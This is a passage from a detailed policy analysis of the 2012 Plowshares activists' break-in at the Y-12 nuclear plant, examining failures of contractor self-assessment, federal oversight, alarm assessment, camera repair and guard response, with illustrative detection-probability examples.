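| A comparable commercial industry | Yes, chiefly aerospace. | Barely. The closest equivalents were probably the two private plants that made fuel for Navy reactors. |
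| A single corporate parent | Yes. Honeywell could apply its own management systems. | Not for security, which two separate contractors shared. |
| Cooperative relations with the site office | Yes, built up over many years. | Possibly, but public documents give little direct evidence. |

Y-12 clearly did not meet the first condition, which mattered most because it limited the damage if the contractor's checks failed. A faulty electronic part can be expensive, but stolen highly enriched uranium could be used in a bomb.

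Cooperation made the reforms easier to introduce at Kansas City, but an inspector can also be too close to the people he inspects. Air Force Brigadier General Sandra Finan led an NNSA task force on security after the break-in. At the hearing published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), she said that federal staff identified with a site's mission after spending their careers there and were not a good source of independent oversight.

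In February 2010, NNSA extended the model to non-nuclear work at Sandia and the Nevada site. A year later, it issued a policy for all its sites. Federal staff were to rely more on contractors' assurance systems for lower-risk work and concentrate on higher-risk activities, such as security. The Kansas City site office had divided its work the same way. Under the policy, security at Y-12 should have received more federal attention.

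### Fewer inspections and fewer findings

Federal checks on security became weaker. GAO reported in May 2014 that HSS had scaled back its comprehensive inspections of NNSA sites from 2010 to 2012. Instead, HSS carried out narrower reviews, such as one of Y-12's guards in 2010, and gave sites technical help when NNSA asked. HSS officials said this let them assist with the reforms and revise their inspection process.

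HSS also issued far fewer formal findings, which oblige NNSA or the contractor to prepare and carry out a corrective action plan. It now preferred to raise issues and recommend improvements, which did not require a plan. It resumed comprehensive inspections in April 2012, covering fewer topics than before, but did not conduct one at Y-12 until August, after the break-in.

Some site offices did fewer inspections of their own and essentially stopped the annual security surveys that DOE policy still required. These offices coordinated their schedules with the contractors and often just observed the contractors' self-inspections.

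As a hypothetical example, if the contractor, the site office and HSS each miss a certain fault 30 percent of the time, and their checks are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the site office instead repeats the contractor's result and HSS does not inspect, the chance of missing the fault rises to 30 percent, even though the contractor is as careful as before.

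### The case for less oversight

The old system did waste effort. Federal and contractor staff told GAO that coordinating their inspections reduced duplication and let them concentrate on risky activities and known problems, instead of covering a broad range of topics every year as the surveys had. Staff at two sites said they spent less time on compliance and had more opportunity to examine whether security worked and why problems occurred. Some also thought HSS's traditional inspections had led to unnecessary requirements and costs.

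The National Research Council gave the reformers independent support in February 2012. Its study of the three weapons laboratories concluded that their safety and security systems had been "strengthened to the point where they no longer need special attention". GAO's David Trimble (2013) quoted this passage to Congress after the break-in, in *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise*. The council also found that trust between NNSA and the laboratories had eroded.

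The study was about managing science and engineering at the laboratories, so it is weak evidence for reducing checks at a uranium plant. By the time it appeared, HSS had been holding back its comprehensive inspections for about two years, so there was probably less recent independent evidence about security at the laboratories too.

Two auditors rejected the idea that too much oversight had caused the security problems. DOE's Inspector General testified in September 2012 that his office had found no evidence that it had, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). GAO's Mark Gaffigan blamed ineffective oversight, according to POGO's *Extensive Oversight of Nuclear Weapons Facilities Not Such Bad Idea After All*. But the reformers' main complaint was that oversight wasted time, and it could have done so without causing security failures.

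At the March 2013 hearing, Finan agreed with part of the complaint, saying that the system demanded burdensome paperwork while NNSA lost the ability to see how well security performed. Deputy Secretary Poneman said his 2010 reform was meant to remove excessive paperwork and return to performance testing. Both wanted more realistic tests, so the reform's stated aim was sound. But DOE cut back its most rigorous tests, the HSS inspections, at the same time.

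The danger of relying on contractors' records was already evident at Livermore in 2008, when an HSS inspection found failures that a federal survey based largely on such records had missed. Livermore's site office responded with more independent testing, while NNSA's 2011 policy moved toward less. Reformers could still argue that surveys like the one at Livermore achieved little.

### From a broken camera to a high rating

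NNSA thought the new model was working well at Y-12. In June 2011 it affirmed that the site's assurance system fully met expectations. Senior officials told the DOE Office of Inspector General that before the break-in they had considered Y-12 one of the most innovative and higher-performing sites.

The table follows the information behind this reputation.

| Step | What happened at Y-12 | Was it new information? |
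|---|---|---|
| Guard post or camera | Sensors gave false alarms and equipment broke. Contractor and federal officials received a daily report of all degraded equipment. | Yes |
| Contractor's self-assessment | The assurance system missed some security problems and gave others positive ratings. | Partly, but it lost much of the bad news |
| Site office's quarterly report to the DNS chief | From at least 2010, the reports showed good performance by the guards and security systems. | No. The site office based them on the self-assessment |
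| NNSA's security rating | NNSA rated the guards and physical security highly. | No. NNSA based the rating on the quarterly reports |
| Contractor's evaluation and fee | NNSA judged the company against a separate performance plan. | Unclear |

The three favourable accounts of Y-12 in the middle of the table therefore all came from the contractor. NNSA may have taken their agreement as confirmation, but the later two repeated the first.

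The Inspector General says the site office sent the quarterly reports, while GAO says the contractor submitted them and left out known security problems. GAO also says site offices and contractors shared responsibility for quarterly reporting, which may explain the difference.

The kind of data in these reports made it easier to overlook problems. GAO's examples include the number of inspections completed and whether security spending stayed within budget. At Livermore, the contractor gave NNSA weekly figures on 17 measures, such as the percentage of guards who had qualified with their weapons. These figures are useful, but many measure activity, and a contractor can complete every planned self-inspection without fixing its broken cameras.

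It is also uncertain how much the ratings affected the contractor's pay. In a 2013 audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that NNSA had not clearly defined how the measures in assurance systems related to the performance plans that determined fees. At one site, several measures corresponded to a single item in the plan, but nobody had worked out how to use them to judge performance on that item. At a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing in February 2013, Representative Jim Cooper of Tennessee said, without giving figures, that as far as he could tell, people had received performance bonuses and excellent ratings despite the failures at Y-12.

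NNSA had one recent check that did not come from the contractor. In May 2012, HSS tested Y-12's alarm system and found a high probability that it would detect intruders. NNSA cited this result in its comments on the Inspector General's report, but the test did not cover the rest of the site's security. A high probability of detection also does not rule out frequent false alarms, because a sensor that reacts to every intruder may also react to every animal.

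### Bad data, unread data and no authority to act

Until after the break-in, Y-12's assurance system did not track key measures of false alarms and equipment maintenance, so a manager who relied on it could not have seen problems in either area. Both turned out to have contributed to the breach. When NNSA affirmed the system in 2011, it also recommended that the contractor improve its monitoring of changes and use the results to improve operations. The Inspector General thought that applying this advice to the repair backlog might have reduced a major cause of the break-in.

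Self-assessment had also missed problems elsewhere. At Sandia, managers had carried out 240 assessments of their safety management since 2006, and only three produced findings serious enough to require a formal corrective plan, although outside reviewers had found numerous significant and repeated weaknesses. The Inspector General blamed a lack of tools and training, so the managers had not necessarily hidden problems.

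Contractor and federal officials at Y-12 both received the daily list of degraded equipment, but neither analysed whether the failures together weakened security across a building or area. One broken camera may matter little if the cameras on either side work, but three broken ones in a row could leave part of a fence out of view. Somebody needed the job of studying the lists as a whole, which another performance measure would not have achieved.

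Even federal officials who understood the problems often believed they could not act. Asked why they had let the repair backlog grow, they told the Inspector General that under the assurance system they "could no longer intervene". They believed they could not press the contractor for repairs as long as it had identified the fault and put a compensatory measure in place. One official had instructions not to evaluate "how" the contractors worked, but to make sure they accomplished the mission. These instructions applied the Kansas City principle to the protection of highly enriched uranium. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Finan described the policy in similar terms, saying NNSA staff were "not really to interact with the contractor in executing security duties".

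NNSA disputed this account. In February 2013, one of its associate administrators said the hands-off policy had never applied to security and that some federal officials had misunderstood it. The written policy supports him, since it directed staff to focus on high-risk activities such as security. NNSA had also said it would keep transactional oversight of nuclear and other highly hazardous work. The site offices still administered the contracts, so they had probably lost little of their formal power.

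But NNSA's leaders had done much to create the misunderstanding. About a week before the break-in, Don Cook, the deputy administrator for defence programmes, said that he had aspired for several years to "eyes on, hands off oversight" of the laboratories and plants. In the passage a congressman read out at the March 2013 hearing, Cook made no exception for security. The NNSA official in charge of security oversight at Sandia told GAO that her office had not received adequate guidance or training on the change. Staff who heard the slogan more often than the exceptions could reasonably conclude that they should not interfere with the contractor's work.

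The March 2012 sensor dispute was also about authority. The federal officials had good information and reported the violation, but the contractor had used NNSA's Policy Letters to approve its own test. When HSS inspected Y-12 after the break-in, it said the contractors' authority to make security decisions appeared "unconstrained".

Federal officials already knew about many of the problems at Y-12, so better data alone would not have been enough. They also needed a clear duty to analyse the information and explicit authority to order repairs.

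The results of hands-off oversight varied by site. Some site offices continued to hold their own security inspections and took steps to verify the contractor's data. The Inspector General found no material problems with the Nevada site's assurance system. After the break-in, an HSS-led review concluded that the risks behind it were concentrated at Y-12 and not prevalent at DOE's other Category I sites. NNSA had approved Y-12's assurance system more than a year before the break-in, although according to Trimble, the site was still adopting the model when the break-in occurred. Supporters could therefore argue that the model failed during a badly managed transition, but security officials at Y-12 told GAO that the change had forced them to rely much more on contractor self-inspections, which were sometimes inadequate.

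## The night of 28 July 2012

NNSA still rated Y-12's security highly when three peace activists entered the site before dawn on Saturday, 28 July 2012. Oak Ridge Today (2012), a local news site, identified them as Megan Rice, 82, of New York; Michael Walli, 63, of Washington, D.C.; and Greg Boertje-Obed, 57, of Duluth, Minnesota. Rice was a nun, Boertje-Obed painted houses, and both men were Army veterans. Police had arrested Rice and Walli at similar protests before, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group.

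### What the activists wanted

The three called their action Transform Now Plowshares. The Plowshares movement takes its name from a verse in Isaiah about beating swords into ploughshares, which is presumably why they brought hammers. A book review on Truthdig describes the movement's members as a handful of activists who break into weapons facilities and splash their blood on weapons as acts of conscience. The reviewer doubted that these break-ins had had much effect on the debate over nuclear arms.

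They also carried copies of a letter saying they had come to "undo the past and present work of Y-12" and to end its expansion, according to an affidavit by Eric Dugger, a special agent of DOE's Inspector General. Huotari (2012), *Special agent says Y-12 intruders entered from north, cut fences, activated alarms*, quoted the affidavit at length. At their trial, however, they denied intending to disrupt the plant. Rice testified that they wanted "to bring healing and forgiveness and love", Oak Ridge Today reported. The letter probably expressed a hope rather than a plan, since hammers and spray paint could not undo anything Y-12 had made.

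Y-12 was an obvious place for such a protest. It processed the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb (Schlosser, *Break-In at Y-12*, 2015). Steven Erhart, the site's top NNSA official, testified at the trial that it still makes the "secondary", the part that turns a simple atomic bomb into a hydrogen bomb. The activists' target was the HEUMF, the fortified building where Y-12 stores its weapons-grade uranium. At a September 2012 hearing, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), Representative Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee said the building held over 100 tons. POGO gave the figure as 300 to 400 metric tons in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*.

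### Over the ridge and through the fences

The three prayed in a church car park, walked a few hundred yards to the site's boundary and cut the fence, according to a sympathetic account by AlterNet (2013). No alarm sounded and no patrol came. According to Dugger's affidavit, they then climbed a partly wooded hill to a second boundary fence on the ridge north of the plant, and walked about 600 metres, crossing a road that employees often used, to the first of the fences with sensors.

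These fences are part of the perimeter intrusion detection and assessment system, a belt of fences, alarms and cameras around Y-12's high-security zone, the Protected Area. The activists used bolt cutters on the first fence, which was eight feet high, then pried it open and crawled through. They set off numerous alarms and sensors as they crossed to the second fence, and severed alarm wires when they cut it. They then cut a third fence and entered the Protected Area.

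The Inspector General counted three cut fences, while the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit counted four in *USA v. Megan Rice* (2015). The fourth is probably the boundary fence, since the Inspector General counted only the fences around the HEUMF.

How long all this took is harder to establish. The Inspector General placed the break-in in the "early morning hours" and gave no clock times. DOE normally keeps its guards' response times secret, but its *National Security Information Declassification Decision* made a one-time exception for this event. John LaForge of the anti-nuclear group Nukewatch, covering the trial for the Duluth Reader (2013), wrote that the activists went undetected for an hour and a half. Walli said they were at the plant for at least two hours. Both estimates probably include the walk from the boundary, where there was no alarm, so they do not measure the guards'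 response time after the sensors went off.

### What the guards did about the alarms

The sensors detected the activists, and the guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off. The site's M&O contractor, B&W Y-12, later told NNSA that the activists had triggered three types of alarm, which together "suggested a pathway was being followed". The Times Free Press, citing the Knoxville News Sentinel, reported that protocol then required a patrol team to go to the point of the break-in. But the Inspector General found that nobody promptly sent an officer.

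The alarms together should have made the guards more suspicious than any single alarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three sensors has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in any 15-minute period. If the false alarms are independent, all three will occur in the same period only 0.1 percent of the time. The true figure would be higher because a storm or a large animal can set off several sensors at once, but a quick look would usually show whether one of these was the cause.

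Two officers had a chance to look. One was at a post inside the HEUMF, next to where the activists were coming through. He checked the area with a camera that could turn and zoom. NNSA's fixed-camera rule allowed such a camera only if it was locked in position, although guard force officials told the Inspector General they had thought a moving one was acceptable. A fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months.

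By then, two of the activists had crawled through the outermost of the three fences and were cutting the next one. The officer had the movable camera's picture of this on his screen but did not notice, so the fact that he had broken the rule on cameras does not alone explain the failure.

At about the same time, another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside. He had a gun port and a viewing window, so he could have made the visual check that usually compensates for a broken camera just by glancing out.

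### At the wall of the uranium store

The activists walked up to the HEUMF and sprayed slogans on it, including "The fruit of justice is peace" and "Woe to the empire of blood". They threw human blood on the outside wall, hung banners and crime-scene tape, and hammered on a corner of the building. They then had time to light candles, sing and break bread. The damage to government property came to $8,000, according to Justia's summary of the appeal ruling, *United States v. Walli* (2015).

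Officers heard the hammering but assumed maintenance workers were making it. POGO's sources gave a similar account of the guard in the nearest tower. They said that the hammering was his first sign of anyone inside the fence, that he could not see who was making the noise because his camera was not working, and that he did little or nothing to investigate.

The officers told the Inspector General that maintenance crews often appeared outside the building without warning, even in the dark. NNSA questioned this after reading a draft of the Inspector General's report. The office that coordinates work at the plant confirmed that roofers, utility repairers and fire personnel did work there early in the morning, but said both contractors helped approve the work beforehand. The Inspector General could not reconcile the two accounts.

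Both could be true, because the guard company could have approved a job without telling the officer on duty that night. Even if unannounced work was common, the officers had a reason to check this time, because the fence alarms had just gone off and a repair crew would not need to cut through the fences.

Officials later gave very different accounts of how far the activists got. At the September hearing, Representative Joe Barton of Texas said that Rice had reached "the inner sanctum of our weapons complex". Chuck Spencer, who became head of B&W Y-12 after the break-in, told employees in his *General Manager's Message* (2013) that the intruders "did not come close" to accessing nuclear material.

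Both descriptions are misleading. The activists never entered the HEUMF or touched any uranium, and Dugger's list of their equipment contains nothing likely to break through a fortified wall. But they had passed every fence and were standing right outside the building that held the uranium. Armed attackers in the same position would have had only the building and the guards left to overcome. How long the building would have delayed them is not public.

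### The first officer

Kirk Garland, who had guarded nuclear weapons sites for about 30 years, was the first officer to reach the activists. He and the second officer to respond both received their orders by cell phone. Site security plans generally prohibited this, and DOE directives made an encrypted radio system the guards' primary means of communication. If the orders had been sent by radio, the other guards could have listened in and the site would have had a recording. Without a recording, investigators had more difficulty reconstructing the night's events.

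Garland told the Inspector General that he noticed the activists only when they walked up to his vehicle and "surrendered". He stayed inside briefly, answering a supervisor's phone call. The activists offered him bread and read him a message about turning weapons into "real life-giving alternatives". He testified at trial that he called in with the words "I've got three peace protesters."

The Inspector General found that Garland should have secured the area immediately. Instead, he let the activists wander around and take things out of their backpacks, and he did not draw his weapon or protect it from being grabbed. His employer, the guard company WSI-Oak Ridge, was harsher in an internal report that B&W Y-12 passed on to NNSA. WSI-Oak Ridge called the video of the encounter "painful and embarrassing" and described Garland chatting through his window, leaning on the vehicle and turning his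 back on the intruders, without handcuffing them or putting them on the ground.

Garland disputed this. "I did my job exactly the way I've been trained for 30 years," he said in an interview (Huotari 2012, *Guard, union president defend security officer performance during Y-12 breach*). He told POGO that he did not recall turning his back, and Rice told POGO that Garland had never taken his eyes off the three activists. By 2014, WSI had dismissed him and he was fighting to get his job back. He argued that he had stopped the activists, detained them and called for backup, and that nobody had been hurt (Jacobson 2014, *Guard Fired in Y-12 Break-in Seeking Job Back*). He also pointed out that the activists had defeated the site's security before he was sent there.

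WSI had a reason to focus on one officer's mistakes, because its own contract was at risk. But its account described a video, and the Inspector General independently found that Garland had looked away from the activists. Rice's statement supports him on that point, though not on the rest. The good outcome is weak evidence that he acted correctly. He was right that the three were peaceful, but he could not have known what was in their backpacks or whether others were hiding nearby.

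His restraint still deserves some credit, since guards were authorised to use deadly force in the area the activists had crossed. But he could have secured the scene without shooting anyone by keeping his distance, ordering the activists to put down their bags and watching them until help arrived.

### The supervisor, the lockdown and the arrest

The next officer on the scene was Sergeant Chad Riggs, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Y-12 protester case expected to go to jury this afternoon* (2013). He was presumably the supervisor whom the Inspector General credited with finally taking control. The supervisor told Garland to cover him while he put on protective gear. Garland did not, and kept looking towards other parts of the site, possibly to check for more intruders. This left the supervisor exposed.

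NNSA's contracting officer, Jill Albaugh, reached much the same conclusion about the response in a letter to B&W Y-12 on 10 August. She wrote that the patrol took too long to arrive and then failed to take control, and that a supervisor eventually took control and removed the protesters (Huotari 2012, *Y-12 cameras weren't working, guards failed to react, federal letter says*).

A lieutenant locked down the entire Protected Area only after the supervisor arrived. The guards then raised vehicle barriers, sent out tactical teams and armoured vehicles, and searched for other trespassers. These were sensible precautions against a larger attack, but the activists had already finished painting the building. Special agents from the Inspector General's office arrested the three and took them to the Blount County jail.

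### Two weeks without nuclear operations

After the break-in, the government halted nuclear operations at Y-12 while it investigated. The shutdown lasted 15 days according to the Sixth Circuit, while POGO counted two and a half weeks from the break-in to the announcement that work would resume. Both figures can be right if the halt began a few days after the break-in, since NNSA authorised the restart on 15 August.

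NNSA justified the restart by citing security improvements and completed training. B&W Y-12 gave more than 4,500 employees additional security training, according to Oak Ridge Today. POGO thought a few days of training was too little after such a serious lapse.

Within 24 hours of the break-in, officials reclassified the cameras as critical equipment, which gave them priority for repair, and work began on all critical devices. The site also began building more fortifications around the HEUMF and took steps to reduce false alarms. By late September, B&W Y-12 said the number of daily alarms had fallen significantly and guards were responding to them better, as quoted in Oak Ridge Today's *B&W Y-12 will terminate WSI Oak Ridge security contract* (2012).

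When the Inspector General's staff toured the HEUMF in August, the broken fixed camera appeared to be working again. But another camera that the site had repaired after the break-in failed within days.

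## Why the defences failed

The fence sensors at Y-12 worked on 28 July 2012. The defences failed at the next step, assessment, because nobody promptly found out what had set off the alarms. The DOE Office of Inspector General published its account of the causes a month later, and HSS followed in September with a 110-page review. A trade newsletter later obtained a heavily redacted copy of the review. According to ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014), HSS called the break-in "a fundamental failure of the security system".

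### Six months without a camera

Y-12 ranked its cameras as "security significant", a step below "critical", so maintenance staff could put off repairing them. Pantex, which also guards Category I material, ranked its cameras as critical. DOE required sites to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but NNSA's own policy set no time limit, so a higher ranking might not have been enough to get the cameras repaired quickly. A senior contractor official at Y-12 told the DOE Office of Inspector General that the site was supposed to repair critical items within five to ten days. The investigators found no such rule, and the official later admitted that the repair times were only a goal.

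DOE had once given sites more specific instructions. General Finan of NNSA's security task force described a 1993 DOE guide in written answers to a House Armed Services subcommittee. Under the guide, sites had to test basic alarm components every week, analyse their false alarm rates and begin repairs within 72 hours. Until they finished a repair, they had to use a substitute that detected intruders as well as the equipment had before it failed. Finan thought the guide was a good starting point for new standards.

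The fixed camera that covered the activists' route had been out for about six months, although it was probably not difficult to repair. In September 2012, HSS head Glenn Podonsky told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that, according to his inspectors, one broken camera had an internal fault that took 24 hours to fix, and another only needed a tripped circuit breaker reset. He did not say which of the two had been out for six months.

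Staff at the site knew about the broken camera but not about another fault. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that one feature of the equipment, which it did not name, had failed. Staff had missed this because their tests checked only that a device was sending a picture, not that all its features worked. Neither the security staff nor the maintenance staff knew how long the feature had been broken. If it had been working, the guards would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone.

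### False alarms and temporary fixes

Y-12's alarm system produced hundreds of false alarms a day, according to Representative Jim Cooper at a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing in February 2013. Gregory Friedman, DOE's Inspector General, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that "critters and squirrels" caused some of them and that the guards had become somewhat numb. An officer who has found an animal behind every alarm for months will expect another one, but the system works only if he still checks each alarm.

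In 2005, a review led by the retired admiral Richard Mies recommended that NNSA site offices regularly compare actual false alarm rates with the assumptions in each site's vulnerability assessment. Without that comparison, an assessment could overstate the protection provided by alarms that guards had learned to ignore. In 2012, Y-12's contractor assurance system still did not track key measures of false alarms.

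The broken camera made false alarms harder to deal with. An operator with a working camera can see in seconds that a squirrel set off an alarm, but without one an officer has to go and look, which gives busy guards more reason to skip the check. One federal official told the DOE Office of Inspector General that cost and risk considerations could lead a site never to repair a device, so that the temporary substitute, known as a compensatory measure, became permanent. A senior NNSA security official thought that overuse of these measures, together with the false alarms, might have made the guards complacent.

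At Pantex, federal officials had to approve compensatory measures. After the break-in, NNSA's local managers concluded that Y-12 should have had the same rule. Approvals that expired every few weeks would have been better still, because someone would have had to justify the broken camera again each time.

Managers kept a daily list of broken equipment but never added up the failures, and the guards often did not know about them. Officers said nobody told them about outages when they came on duty, so they learned that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it after an alarm went off.

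Using cell phones instead of radios was probably a less important cause, since the calls came after the guards had neglected the alarms. It did show the same confusion over rules, because NNSA's policy, unlike DOE's directives, did not specifically give radio priority.

### How one weak step undoes three fences

An example with invented numbers shows why assessment mattered so much. Suppose an intruder has to cross three fences. At each fence, the sensor has a 0.9 chance of firing and the guards have a 0.9 chance of correctly assessing the alarm, so the chance of detection is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the fences are independent, the chance that the intruder crosses all three undetected is 0.19 × 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.007, so the overall chance of detection is about 0.993.

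Now suppose broken cameras and false alarms reduce the chance of a correct assessment to 0.2, while the sensors work as well as before.

| Quality of assessment | Detection at one fence | Detection over three fences |
|---|---|---|
| Good (0.9), independent for each alarm | 0.81 | 0.993 |
| Poor (0.2), independent for each alarm | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Poor (0.2), same camera and officer for all three alarms | 0.18 | 0.20 |

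The last row is lower because all three fences rely on the same camera and the same officer, so they no longer give the guards three separate chances. At least one sensor will almost certainly fire (0.999), but the camera and officer together have a 0.2 chance of assessing the alarm correctly. A fourth fence or perfect sensors would leave the chance of detection at about 0.20. A roving patrol with an independent 0.3 chance of spotting the intruder would raise it to 0.44, which is one reason Y-12's decision to cut its patrols mattered.

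The real situation was probably somewhere between the last two rows. One officer had a movable camera and another had a window, so the guards had at least two separate chances to see the activists. But both officers dealt with the same false alarms, and the same habits may have made them both careless.

### The barrier NNSA left out

Detecting intruders is useful only if the remaining barriers delay them for longer than the guards take to arrive. Deputy Secretary Poneman told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that guards would have arrived within one or two minutes if the system had worked properly.

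In the same invented example, suppose an intruder needs 150 seconds to reach the building after setting off the first alarm, 90 seconds after the second and 30 seconds after the third. If the guards take one minute to respond, the third alarm comes too late, and the chance of detection in time is 0.96 with good assessment and 0.33 with poor, independent assessment. If the guards take two minutes, only the first alarm comes early enough, and the chances fall to 0.81 and 0.18.

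NNSA had planned an additional barrier to delay intruders at the HEUMF, but dropped it during construction, which finished in 2008. Other parts of the Protected Area had such barriers. One official told the DOE Office of Inspector General that the building's own security features made the barrier unnecessary, while others said NNSA had left it out to save money. The Inspector General concluded that similar barriers would have complicated, delayed or perhaps prevented the intrusion.

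In the example, a barrier that takes 60 seconds to cross would again give guards who need two minutes enough time to respond to the second alarm. With poor assessment, the chance of detection in time would rise from 0.18 to 0.33. Restoring good assessment without a barrier would raise it to 0.81. In the actual break-in, an extra minute would probably have made little difference, because the activists spent far longer at the wall before anyone came. A barrier would have helped mainly if it had stopped them completely.

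### Guards, money and contracts

Mistakes by individual guards explain part of the failure. If either of the officers with a view of the fences had paid attention, the guards could have stopped the activists before they reached the building.

But several people made similar mistakes within a short time, which suggests a common cause. Officers dismissed the hammering as well as the alarms, and guard force officials thought the movable camera was acceptable. Replacing the two officers would not have fixed the camera, reduced the false alarms or corrected the officials' misunderstanding.

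A shortage of money explains more of the failure. Y-12 was making $85 million of security improvements, and its maintenance workers had to install the new equipment as well as repair the old, without any additional staff. According to ExchangeMonitor, HSS found that managers had moved maintenance workers to the installation of a new intrusion detection system, Argus, to finish it by the end of fiscal year 2012. The repair backlog grew as a result. Y-12 had asked for more alarm technicians, but NNSA headquarters recommended cutting their number, even though alarm maintenance was already inadequate.

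Y-12 was therefore neglecting its existing alarm system partly to install a better one. The contractor's incentives encouraged this, since HSS found that some of them rewarded finishing projects early and under budget. Repairing a camera was also a less visible achievement than installing a new system by a deadline, because it only restored the site to the condition it should already have been in.

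Still, the site's security budget of about $150 million was probably large enough. In written answers to the House Armed Services subcommittee, NNSA's acting administrator, Neile Miller, put the cost of the immediate corrective actions in fiscal year 2012 at about $13.7 million, of which about $10.7 million came from security funds the site already had. Y-12 could evidently find money for repairs once it considered them urgent, and resetting a circuit breaker costs almost nothing. The site was short of technicians mainly because of how it set its priorities.

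The separate contracts for equipment and guards made it easier to set the wrong priorities. During the improvement programme, the guard company raised many concerns and sometimes recommended delaying the work. A joint working group agreed that some of the problems were significant for security and needed to be resolved. B&W Y-12's project manager nevertheless decided that many of them did not affect the protection of the site's materials, and left them for another part of the company to handle later. He could not tell the DOE Office of Inspector General exactly how many had been addressed by the time of the break-in.

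A single company would have had less excuse for leaving cameras broken, because its own guards would have had to work without them. But separate contracts were neither necessary nor sufficient for a security failure. The Nevada site also used them and had no comparable break-in, while Livermore's guards worked directly for its M&O contractor and still failed their 2008 inspection.

### Oversight and culture

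Weak oversight explains why the problems lasted. HSS found serious problems at Y-12 during a comprehensive inspection in 2008, and NNSA had corrected them by 2009. Podonsky told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the improvements deteriorated in 2010 and 2011. He thought the break-in might not have happened if the site had maintained them. At the same hearing, Representative Marsha Blackburn cited a Washington Post story about classified DOE reports from 2010 that described inoperable cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards.

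The timing supports this explanation, because HSS cut back its comprehensive inspections in the same years. The favourable HSS report of May 2012, which NNSA had cited in the site's defence, also proved to be weak evidence. Poneman later told the House Armed Services subcommittee that it came from an assistance visit on a few narrow issues. HSS's senior managers had never reviewed or approved it, and its author received a formal reprimand for misrepresenting what it was.

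Federal managers had a problem similar to the guards' false alarms. NNSA Administrator Thomas D'Agostino said that reports to Washington had contained warning signs, but that a real warning gets lost when there are too many indicators. More reporting would not have solved this, just as more sensors would not have helped an officer who ignored alarms.

When the House Armed Services subcommittee asked three investigators whether excessive rules were to blame, as some people claimed, all three rejected the idea. Finan argued almost the opposite, that NNSA had replaced DOE's security orders with looser policies and had no clear standards for measuring performance. Poneman said DOE's own reform of its directives had not contributed, since none of the studies had pointed to the revised directives. That defence covers only the directives themselves. Finan also found that officials had misinterpreted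 or misapplied DOE's 2010 reform plan in ways that weakened federal assessments, and GAO reported in 2014 that DOE and NNSA had themselves identified some of the reforms at Y-12 as causes of the break-in.

The remaining explanation is culture. Donald Alston, a retired Air Force major general who reviewed DOE's nuclear security for the Energy Secretary, blamed ineffective oversight and a culture that readily accepted security deficiencies. That fits Y-12, where managers saw the same broken equipment on their lists every day and came to accept it. But culture is hard to separate from the other causes. According to ExchangeMonitor, HSS traced the site's poor culture partly to weak federal oversight and the contract's incentives. If so, telling employees to care more about security would achieve little unless NNSA also changed what it checked and paid for.

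The evidence best supports a combination of these explanations. Y-12 spent its maintenance effort elsewhere and let its ability to assess alarms decline. Federal officials knew about the decline but did not make the contractor stop it. This weakness led to a break-in when the guards also made mistakes.

### Would a tougher threat policy have helped?

DOE's 2008 threat policy assumed that attackers would be armed terrorists, a far stronger force than the three activists. A site that could defeat such terrorists should have stopped the activists easily, at least once it had detected them.

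A stricter policy would mainly have required more guards, better weapons and stronger walls. These help guards win a fight (neutralization), but they don't help them notice an intruder. Suppose extra guards raise neutralization from 0.8 to 0.95, and every alarm comes early enough for guards to respond. With the good assessment in the first row of the table, the system's effectiveness rises from 0.79 to 0.94. With the shared camera and officer in the last row, it rises only from 0.16 to 0.19, so the site would have spent a great deal of money for very little extra protection.

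The strongest counterargument is that expectations about the policy affected the site's spending, since NNSA had suspended Y-12's work towards full compliance because it expected a less demanding policy. A tougher policy would have made the suspension harder to justify and might have led NNSA to restore the missing barrier or keep more patrols. Because the requirements are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the suspended work included anything that would have stopped the activists.

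Even so, the direct causes did not depend on how many terrorists DOE assumed. A policy that assumed more attackers would not have made a contractor repair a camera within 24 hours or an officer look out of a window. If the vulnerability assessment had still assumed that the guards responded properly to every alarm, a stricter policy could even have given false comfort, because Y-12 would have appeared ready for a stronger enemy on the basis of detection it did not have.

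Limits on repair times and false alarm rates, along with unannounced tests in which someone approaches the fence, would probably have been more useful requirements. Such tests do not need an elite mock attacker, and a few people with bolt cutters would have been enough to expose Y-12's problem. After the break-in, DOE told HSS to include more tests with little or no notice.

### Was Y-12 unusual?

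After the break-in, the Energy Secretary ordered HSS to look for similar problems at every DOE site with Category I material. The review concluded that the risks were concentrated at Y-12 and not prevalent elsewhere. Some independent evidence supports this. Pantex had stricter rules for cameras and compensatory measures, and NNSA headquarters officials told the DOE Office of Inspector General that similar sites appeared to repair critical equipment in less than 24 hours, though the investigators did not verify that figure. Alston also told the House Armed Services subcommittee that other sites had performed satisfactorily under the same hands-off oversight.

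Finan, however, found that flaws in NNSA's organisation and its way of assessing security affected all its sites, and that federal staff differed widely in how they carried out their oversight. Alston worried that other sites saw the break-in as Oak Ridge's mistake and were not looking hard enough for the same weaknesses in their own security. HSS meant its first reviews to find urgent problems quickly. Full inspections, including mock attacks, would follow, and it planned to complete them by October 2013.

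These findings are compatible if other sites shared Y-12's management problems but not its broken equipment. Under weak oversight, a site's security depends heavily on its own staff. Conscientious managers could have kept Pantex in good condition even if NNSA had no way of detecting a lapse. HSS's conclusion is therefore good evidence of the other sites' condition in 2012, but weaker evidence that they would stay that way.

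### What commandos would have faced

The site's supporters could argue that real attackers would have met a very different response. Friedman's testimony to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce gave this some support. He said sharpshooters on the guard force had told his investigators that they might have shot the activists, or tried to, if they had had a clear view of them. He described the guards as highly trained and said some were former Navy SEALs. Poneman added that there were many more layers of protection between the fences and the uranium.

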